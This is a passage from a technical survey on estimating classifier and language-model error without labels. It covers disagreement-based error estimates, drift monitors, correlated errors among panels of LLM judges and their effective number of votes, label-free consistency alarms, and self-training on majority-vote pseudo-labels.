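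Suppose 80% of runs classify each of 1,000 photographs as "cat" and 20% as "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 800 of the photographs show cats and 200 show dogs. Two random runs disagree about a photograph with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A random run misclassifies 20% of the 800 cats and 80% of the 200 dogs, which is 160 + 160 = 320 photographs, or 32%. If a fraction $q$ of runs predict "cat", both rates equal $2q(1-q)$. Averaging over all values of $q$ gives the theorem that if the ensemble is calibrated on some data, the expected disagreement on that data equals the expected test error.

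The theorem also holds for more than two classes, and under a weaker condition that averages calibration over the classes. It makes no assumption about the type of classifier. Because the seeds are independent, two runs give independent answers to any given photograph. Their errors are still correlated across photographs, because most runs get certain photographs wrong.

Calibration is a strong assumption. If only 600 of the 1,000 photographs showed cats, disagreement would still be 32%, but the error rate would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. When every run gives the same answer, $q$ is 1, so calibration requires that answer to be right. Calibration therefore allows runs to share many errors, but not errors that all of them make.

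### Checking calibration requires labels

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. For networks that differed only in their initial weights, the gap was 3.0 percentage points and the calibration error was 9.8. But measuring the calibration error on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error rate directly.

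*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the approach circular for this reason. Its shorter proof shows that the chance that two random runs agree is the accuracy the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct, so disagreement is the ensemble's prediction of its own error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration with labels would defeat the purpose, but suggest that developers may be able to assume calibration on data like the training data.

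Estimating error from disagreement is harder when the new data differ from the training data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same ten classes from another source. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, and on both it got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement. The method is therefore least reliable when the data have changed and the networks disagree most, which is when developers most need it. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory does not explain.

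The equality can hold under some large changes in the data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs, the equality held approximately for all but three of the 12 changes of style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

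Agreement can also remain useful for ranking when calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on changed data, reports much higher calibration errors on two changed image collections than on the original. The rank correlations between agreement and accuracy were still 0.926 and 0.979. These correlations don't measure how accurate the estimates themselves were.

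### Training an ensemble to find a model's mistakes

If networks repeat a model's mistakes too often, developers can train them to disagree with it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, used pseudo-labels for this purpose. Their method estimates the accuracy of a fixed model on a set of new, unlabeled inputs:

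1. Train several networks, usually five, on the model's original labeled data.
2. Mark each new input on which the networks' majority vote differs from the model's answer.
3. Use the majority's answers as pseudo-labels for the marked inputs. Train the networks further on the original data and the marked inputs, giving the pseudo-labels a tenth of the weight.
4. Return to step 2, for five rounds in total. The share of inputs left unmarked is the estimated accuracy.

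Correct pseudo-labels help the networks detect similar mistakes in the next round. Wrong ones do less harm than in ordinary self-training, because the networks only need to keep disagreeing with the model on the marked inputs.

The method depends on three conditions. The networks must usually be right where the model is right. They must keep disagreeing with the model on the marked inputs. On the model's mistakes that are not yet marked, they must either be right or give varied answers. If most of the networks confidently repeat one of the model's mistakes, the method counts that mistake as a correct answer.

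Chen and colleagues consider these conditions mild. They checked them on a model trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits with colored backgrounds. The networks erred on 3.4% of the inputs that the model got right and agreed with it on 0.7% of the marked inputs. On the model's mistakes that the networks had neither marked nor confidently corrected, two networks disagreed at least 27% of the time. Even with these favorable values, the theorem guarantees an estimate only to within about 16 percentage points at best for a model that is right on half the inputs.

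The real estimates were often much closer. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for 59 pairs of training and test data. The baseline uses the model's average confidence in its answers as the estimate of its accuracy. One version of the method forms an ensemble from networks that start with different random weights. The other trains a network to represent old and new inputs similarly, and uses copies saved during training as the ensemble.

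| Data | Average confidence | Random weights | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (12 pairs) | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects (6) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures (19) | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras (10) | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Product reviews (12) | 29.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Which version works best depends on the data. Matching representations worked less well on the wildlife pictures, where the mix of animals differed between training and test data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that getting the best results requires some prior knowledge of the data.

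The method can estimate accuracy well even when many of the inputs it marks as mistakes are correct classifications. On product reviews, its F1 score, which combines the share of marked inputs that are real mistakes with the share of real mistakes that it marks, was only 0.43. It marked about as many reviews as there were mistakes, so more than half of the marked reviews must have been classified correctly. These wrongly marked reviews and the missed mistakes canceled out in the accuracy estimate.

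### Agreement-on-the-line

Developers can also use labels from the original data to correct the estimate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on original and changed data. On many datasets, the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data lie close to a straight line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of networks then lie on nearly the same line:

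$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{old}}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Agreement needs no labels, so developers can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement rates and then convert each network's accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data. For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement rates give $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A network with 90% accuracy on clear pictures then has an estimated accuracy of 81% in fog. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 80%.

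A refined version also uses each network's agreement rates on the new data. For each pair of networks, it assumes that the gap between their average accuracy and their agreement, on the transformed scale, is $a$ times as large on new data as on old data. With at least three networks, the resulting equations determine every network's accuracy. The next table shows this version's results.

| Changed data | Fit of accuracy line ($R^2$) | Fit of agreement line ($R^2$) | Slopes (accuracy, agreement) | Average deviation |
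|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.83, 0.87 | 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.77, 0.84 | 3.9 points |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70, 0.41 | 5.0 points |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37, 0.38 | 5.5 points |

The relation fails for the wildlife and tissue images. On the tissue images, networks with the same accuracy on old data differ widely in accuracy on new data, so no line can predict the new accuracy from the old. Agreement rates also scatter in these cases, which warns developers of the problem without new labels. The warning doesn't catch every failure. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 fits almost perfectly but has a different slope from the accuracy line, and developers could not see this difference without labels.

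The match between the two lines also appears to be specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbor methods and other older classifiers, agreement often follows a line with a different slope. Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks are different.

### Why no method works for every change

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating accuracy on new data requires some assumption about how the data changed. Even with perfect knowledge of the labeled old data and the unlabeled new data, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is identifiable only if the assumptions determine how likely each label is for each new input.

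For example, a clinic classifies patients as ill if they cough. At first, half its patients are ill, 90% of the ill patients cough, and 30% of the healthy ones do, so the classifier misclassifies 20% of patients. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%.

There are two simple explanations. Illness may have become more common while its symptoms stayed the same, which is called label shift. Then 80% of patients are now ill, and the classifier errs on 14%. Or coughing may have become more common, perhaps because of pollen, while the chance that a coughing patient is ill stayed the same. This is called covariate shift, and the error rate is then about 22%. The classifier has improved under label shift and worsened under covariate shift, but the unlabeled data are identical, so any method that estimates the error correctly in one case must be wrong in the other.

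Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method that relies on its own assumption. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the known error rate, then estimates the error on new data as the share of new inputs below that threshold. In their tests, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But in Baek and colleagues' comparison, it was off by about 12 percentage points on both the wildlife and the tissue images. Steinhardt and Liang's three-view method avoids the impossibility result by instead assuming that the views are conditionally independent.

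### Alarms for deployed models

Recent methods often test only whether a deployed model has become noticeably worse and needs human review, which is easier than estimating its accuracy. A useful monitor must detect harmful changes while ignoring harmless ones.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that replaces the last layer of a neural network with a probability distribution over possible outputs. D3M draws many alternative sets of answers for a batch of inputs and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers. Developers first collect these rates for batches of ordinary data. After deployment, D3M raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is higher than, for example, 90% of the collected rates, which should keep false alarms on unchanged data to about 10%.

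The table gives the share of harmful changes detected with batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Detectron, an older method, trains networks to disagree on the new inputs while staying correct on the training data.

| Data | D3M (10, 20, 50 inputs) | Detectron (10, 20, 50 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38%, 25%, 69% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version | 40%, 45%, 74% | 37%, 54%, 83% |
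| Tissue images, other hospitals | 89%, 93%, 99% | 97%, 100%, 96% |

Detectron had a higher detection rate in most of these tests, but it needs the training data and further training after deployment, while D3M needs neither. D3M's detection rate also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points when tested with 50 heart patients, so a developer who trains a single monitor could get a much worse one than the average suggests.

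Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018. Its accuracy hardly fell in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change, as did all the other monitors they tested.

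CALD is a newer monitor for networks that classify rows of a table using labeled examples included in their input. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested it on two such networks, TabPFN and TabICL. CALD briefly trains the network's final layers to disagree with its original predictions on a new batch while still classifying a set of labeled "anchor" inputs correctly. If the batch resembles the anchors, these goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If it doesn't, the network can change its predictions on the batch without doing worse on the anchors. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low.

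They tested 14 changes in data, using batches of 128 inputs and a threshold set for 5% false alarms on unchanged data. They counted as harmful the seven changes that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The averages below, calculated from their results for individual datasets, include two simpler monitors. One uses only the network's confidence in its answers, and the other, GradOrth, uses gradients.

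| Monitor | Harmful changes detected | False alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence alone | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% |

The 5% limit applies only when the data have not changed at all. On harmless changes, CALD raised an alarm about half the time. It almost always raised one on the bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just below the threshold for harm, so some of these false alarms may be useful warnings. But it also almost always raised one on the hospital-readmission data, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points. CALD with TabICL has a better balance than confidence alone, though the advantage is modest for a method that must train the network on every batch.

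Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset using data known to have changed, which developers wouldn't have in advance, but they report that a fixed rate detects changes about as well on average. They also exclude changes in how labels relate to inputs, which can make a model wrong even when its inputs stay the same.

Disagreement is a weaker signal for decision trees that learn continuously from a stream of data than for neural networks. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an ensemble on reversed pseudo-labels from two consecutive windows of data and checked whether disagreement within the copies differed. On one artificial stream with five abrupt changes, an ensemble of neural networks detected changes after 685 inputs on average,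 with one false alarm. Tree ensembles took 1,400 inputs and raised 17 false alarms. A detector that used true labels took 33 inputs and raised two false alarms. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the tree ensembles' results to rigidity, since trees learn mainly by adding branches and can barely adjust existing ones.

### When the learner changes instead of the data

Most of these tests keep the model fixed and change the data, whereas a self-training learner can get worse on the same data. Baek and colleagues came closest to testing a changing learner when they saved copies of one network during training and estimated each copy's accuracy on changed data. The estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But this network learned from correct labels and was improving.

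False pseudo-labels could have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, retraining taught three drifting classifiers the same mistake and raised their error rates from 10% to 19%. If the same happened to yes-or-no networks whose disagreement had matched their 10% error rate, their disagreement would fall to 9%, because they would all agree on the affected tenth of inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions, lists drift that affects all models identically among the changes that disagreement cannot detect.

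An alarm based on high disagreement would not go off in this example. D3M's reference rates describe one network, so developers would also have to collect new ones after each retraining, and the shared mistake would then count as normal. Chen and colleagues' ensemble would be no better if it trained on the same pseudo-labels as the model it checks. CALD's labeled anchors would be more useful, because developers could measure each new version's accuracy on them, provided the learner never trains on them.

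## Panels of language models judging without an answer key

Developers now use language models to grade other language models, because open-ended questions have no answer key and people are too slow and expensive to grade millions of answers. A judge model typically reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers can use its verdicts to rank models on a leaderboard or to choose which answers a model learns from. When used for training, the verdicts are pseudo-labels, so the trained model may learn the judge's mistakes.

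A single judge has biases, such as a preference for long answers or for whichever answer comes first. Developers therefore often ask several models and take a majority vote, hoping that different models make different mistakes. Like the anaesthetists' ratings, the resulting data have several verdicts per item and no true labels. Dawid and Skene's model applies directly if the judges' verdicts are independent given the true label.

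### How many independent votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this assumption fails for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and treated the most common human label as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

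For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors:

$$\phi_{12} = \frac{e_{12} - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391. At that correlation, two judges with a typical error rate of 32.5% both err on about 19% of items, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

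The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a panel size. Take the share of $k$ judges that err on an item. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, this share has variance $\sigma^2/k$ when errors are independent, and $1 + (k-1)\bar\phi$ times as much when their average correlation is $\bar\phi$. A panel of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would have the same variance if

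$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

As $k$ grows, the panel's effective number of independent votes approaches $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same average correlation would never raise it to three.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. Even on the 319 items where all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

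Some of these items are ambiguous, and a judge that picks the second most common human label counts as wrong. To test whether this ambiguity explained the correlation between judges' errors, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so ambiguity for people explains little of the original correlation. Some items could still be hard for models but easy for people. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better, it was equivalent to 1.99. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the MNLI figure to 1.94.

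Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. That panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed each of its members.

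Developers need labels to calculate the effective number of votes, because the formula uses the judges' errors rather than their agreement. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 labeled items.

### Better judges share more of their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the rates were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection chose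 the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Shared errors distort the grades that a judge gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Let $e_J$ be the judge's error rate, $e_{JM}$ the rate at which judge and graded model are both wrong, and $s$ the share of those joint errors on which they give the same answer. The judge accepts the wrong answers it shares and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong itself, so

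$$\text{grade} - \text{true accuracy} = s\,e_{JM} - (e_J - e_{JM}).$$

Suppose the judge errs on 20% of questions and $s$ is 0.6. A model with 60% accuracy that shares 18 percentage points of the judge's error gets a grade of 68.8%, while a model with 90% accuracy that shares nine points gets only 84.4%. Kim and colleagues found that, in practice, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The formula also implies that grades are unreliable for detecting drift, because when a model replaces a right answer with the judge's wrong one, its grade rises even though its accuracy falls.

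Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
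| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. As with NELL's dependence score, this ratio is high partly because errors are rare. This panel has the fewest effective votes but the highest accuracy, so the effective number of votes is a poor guide for choosing a panel. It is more useful for deciding how much to trust a panel's result.

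Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this with a panel of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each and worth about 3.5 independent votes. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the panel significantly preferred the better answers. For one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each answer pair as one observation. Only the first test was significant in 28% of sets. This happened in 22% of sets for questions about facts and at most 2% for mathematics.

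### Weighting judges without labels

Kohli tested whether Dawid and Skene's model could recover some of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The last column in the table shows how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges kept their own error patterns but voted independently.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
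| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The model closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair, since developers need labels to know which judge is best. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so a developer without labels would still gain from using the panel. Weighting votes by the judges' measured accuracies, which requires labels, raised the MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

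*CARE* models the shared influences themselves. If all judges like long answers, for example, their scores depend on both quality and length. The method starts from the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are independent once all the other scores are known. The method splits the matrix into two parts,

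$$\Theta = S - L,$$

where $S$ is mostly zeros and holds direct links between judges, and $L$ has low rank and holds the effects of hidden factors. For continuous scores, it takes the leading eigenvector of $L$ as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

This choice assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length were a stronger shared influence, the method would measure length instead, just as a large enough cartel determines the covariance ranking. Developers can check the choice against a few human ratings.

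The identifiability proof also requires the hidden factors to affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. If higher quality and greater length both raise every judge's score, their patterns cannot be orthogonal. A bias common to the whole panel therefore breaks the condition, although the method tolerates small violations. In tests on 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* instead estimates how strongly pairs of judges depend on each other and uses EM to infer the true labels.

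Dawid and Skene's model has another weakness when the judges rate only a few items. With ratings from 1 to 5, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 entries, and 50 items are too few to estimate them well. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, describes each judge with five numbers instead. If item $i$ has hidden quality $\theta_i$, judge $j$ gives it at least the $k$-th rating above the lowest with probability

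$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j \theta_i - \beta_{jk})}}.$$

The four thresholds $\beta_{jk}$ describe how strict the judge is. The sensitivity $\alpha_j$ describes how closely the ratings follow quality, and judges with higher sensitivity get more weight.

Ahn tested the method with five judges on news summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows rank correlations with human ratings for all items and for random sets of 50.

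| Items | Average rating | Dawid and Skene | *CARE* | *AGORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.556 |
| Summaries, sets of 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue, sets of 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| Translations, sets of 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

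On the summaries, Dawid and Skene's model matches *AGORA* when it has all 1,600 items, but when it has only 50 it loses most of its advantage over the average rating. The gains are modest, and gemma-4-31B, a judge outside the panel, scored 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432 alone, about as well as the best combination of the panel's five judges.

The weights may be more useful than the combined ratings. Across 14 judges, they had rank correlations of 0.65, 0.82 and 0.66 with how well each judge's ratings matched people's, so they rank the judges reasonably well without labels. But Ahn's model also assumes that judges are independent given an item's quality, so a group with a common bias could gain too much weight. The robustness tests added judges that rated at random or reversed another judge's ratings. Such judges are easier to discount than a group with a common bias because they disagree with the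 rest.

Developers can also get more information from a panel by asking the same question in different ways. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, swapped the order of the answers or changed the grading instructions and recorded how much the judges' probabilities moved. They combined these shifts with two measures of uncertainty to give each verdict a risk score. Averaged over five benchmarks, two of which had no such repeated questions, the majority vote was wrong on 27% of items. The error rate was 14.7% among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, and 17.4% among the half where the panel's average probability was least uncertain.

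On items where at least 80% of judges agreed, the score also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the other measures did. In one case, the judges unanimously picked the wrong answer, but their probabilities shifted sharply under the changed conditions. Ba and colleagues warn that a verdict with a low score can still be wrong if the judges share systematic errors.

### What a few labels add

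With some human labels, developers can measure a judge's errors directly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model fails, for example by giving unsafe answers, from a small set that people labeled and a much larger set that only a judge labeled. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $T$ the share of failures that the judge flags and $F$ the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake, then it flags a share

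$$q = F + (T-F)\,\theta.$$

This is the formula for positive tests in Hui and Walter's method, with human labels in place of a second test and a second population. Suppose the judge flags 24% of 10,000 answers, $T$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%. The failure rate is then 0.14/0.7 = 20%. If $F$ were really 13%, the failure rate would be about 16%. An error of three points in $F$ is common with 100 human labels.

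To limit such errors, Shen and colleagues use the human labels to calculate a range of plausible values for $T$ and $F$, then find the most likely failure rate with both kept within their ranges. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The ranges can introduce some bias if they exclude the true values.

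Their variance formula for the version without such ranges also shows that a large supply of judge labels can add little. In the example, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels give about the same precision as 174 human labels alone, and unlimited judge labels would raise this equivalent to only about 175. This approach needs no assumption about how judges' errors coincide, but the labeled answers must be representative, so developers would need new labels if the graded model changed and began making mistakes that the judge rarely notices.

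Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studies how to use a limited number of labels with a large panel. Li keeps every judge instead of using the labels to pick the most accurate ones, as developers often do. The method weights each judge by its record on the labeled items, then adjusts the combined probabilities to match the labels. A judge that was right on $c$ of $n$ labeled items gets a weight of $\ln\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$. This weight is negative if the judge was usually wrong, so the labels also resolve the flip symmetry.

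Li compared the two strategies on four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges. The loss was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. Calibration mattered more than the choice of weighting method. Calibrating Dawid and Skene's model reduced its loss from 0.470 to 0.006.

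These losses look too low to be right. Each verdict on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.69 to the sum, so the full panel's loss of 0.0157 on JudgeBench, the benchmark with 38 judges, means that at most 2.3% of its verdicts were wrong. Before calibration, 26% were wrong. Calibration only rescales one combined score, so it should not remove nearly all the errors. It could do so if the program coded the better answer as 1 in almost every pair, because the calibrator could then learn to predict 1 regardless of the votes. Unless the low losses are explained, Li's comparison is weak evidence for keeping every judge.

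Hossain and colleagues used about 100 labels for the simpler task of choosing a rule to combine the judges' votes. In their controlled tests, the best rule depended on whether errors were shared by most judges or only by a small group. On each of eight datasets of factual claims, however, the labels led them to choose a plain majority vote.

### Alarms that use only arithmetic

Developers who don't need an estimate of accuracy can check judges without labels or assumptions about their errors. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no item, one of them must be wrong, so two judges that disagree on 20 of 100 items make at least 20 errors between them and cannot both be more than 90% accurate. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) develops this kind of reasoning into an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must have failed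 a requirement set by the developer.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, extends the alarm to any number of labels. Let $Q_k$ be the number of items whose correct label is $k$, and $R_l$ the number of times a judge answered $l$. Let $n_{kl}$ be the number of items with correct label $k$ that the judge labeled $l$. Only the $R_l$ are known, but the other counts must be whole numbers of at least zero that satisfy

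$$\sum_l n_{kl} = Q_k, \qquad \sum_k n_{kl} = R_l.$$

If the developer requires each judge to be right on more than a share $x$ of the items with each label, then $n_{kk} > xQ_k$ must also hold. For any assumed set of $Q_k$, finding such counts is an integer linear program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The alarm tries every possible set of $Q_k$ (351 sets for 25 items and three labels) and goes off if none of them allows all the judges to meet the requirement.

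This method cannot raise a false alarm if the program is correct and every item has a correct label. The real answer key corresponds to one of the sets, so if the judges meet the requirement, at least one solution exists. Shared errors do not affect this guarantee, because the program allows every combination of mistakes.

Separate counts for each judge show only that judges use the labels at different rates. With two judges and $Q$ yes-or-no items, the constraints trigger the alarm when the judges' numbers of yes answers differ by at least $(1-x)Q$. Two judges that gave opposite answers to every item, but each said yes half the time, would not trigger it. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes further equations for pairs of answers to the same item, which would catch this case.

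Both 2025 papers test the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. For each comparison, GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators had chosen answer A, answer B or a tie. The creators chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts trigger the alarm for any requirement above 46%. That figure appears to be a mistake, because both graders would exceed 46% under the answer key in the next table.

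| Creators' choice | GPT-4's choice | Comparisons | A possible answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 A |
| A | B | 2 | 2 B |
| B | B | 10 | 10 B |
| Tie | A | 1 | 1 A |
| Tie | B | 6 | 4 B, 2 ties |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | 3 ties |

With this key, the creators are right on 3 of 4 As, 10 of 16 Bs and all five ties, while GPT-4 is right on every A and B and on 3 of 5 ties. Both are at least 60% accurate on every label, so their answers cannot prove that either falls below 50%. The separate counts justify an alarm only for requirements above two thirds. Measured against human experts, the creators were right on 25% of As and GPT-4 on 14% of ties, so an alarm set at 50% would have been correct, even though the graders' answers don't prove it. The program presumably missed some solutions. This doesn't undermine the guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee depends on a correct implementation.

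Judges that agree on everything never trigger the alarm, because their shared answers could all be correct. When the alarm does go off, it doesn't show which judge failed, or whether the questions had correct answers at all. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend panels large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once. This helps less if the members share most of their errors, as Kohli's judges did.

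The alarm would also miss drift that spreads to every judge. Suppose a developer requires 88% accuracy and applies the simple rule for pairs to the three classifiers that began with 90%. At first, each pair disagrees on 18% of items, so both members of a pair cannot be more than 91% accurate. That limit is above 88%, so there is no alarm. When one classifier learns the new mistake, it disagrees with each of the others on 25.2% of items. The limit for those pairs falls to 87.4%, and the alarm goes off. Once all three have learned the mistake, each pair disagrees on only 16.2% of items and the alarm stops, although all three are now 81% accurate.

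## Language models trained on their own majority vote

A single language model can also supply several votes, because it picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Developers use this to get better answers by sampling many and keeping the most common one. They can also treat the winning answer as a pseudo-label and train the model on it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, do this in a loop:

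1. Sample several answers (32 in most of their experiments) to each question in a batch.
2. Take the most common final answer to each question as its pseudo-label.
3. Give each sampled answer a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded answers become more likely, then repeat with the adjusted model.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores instead of examples to copy. A closely related method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), applies the same loop to the test questions. NELL retrained in a similar loop, but in these methods all the votes come from one model, so they lack even the limited variety of a panel of different models.

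### A question with a wrong majority

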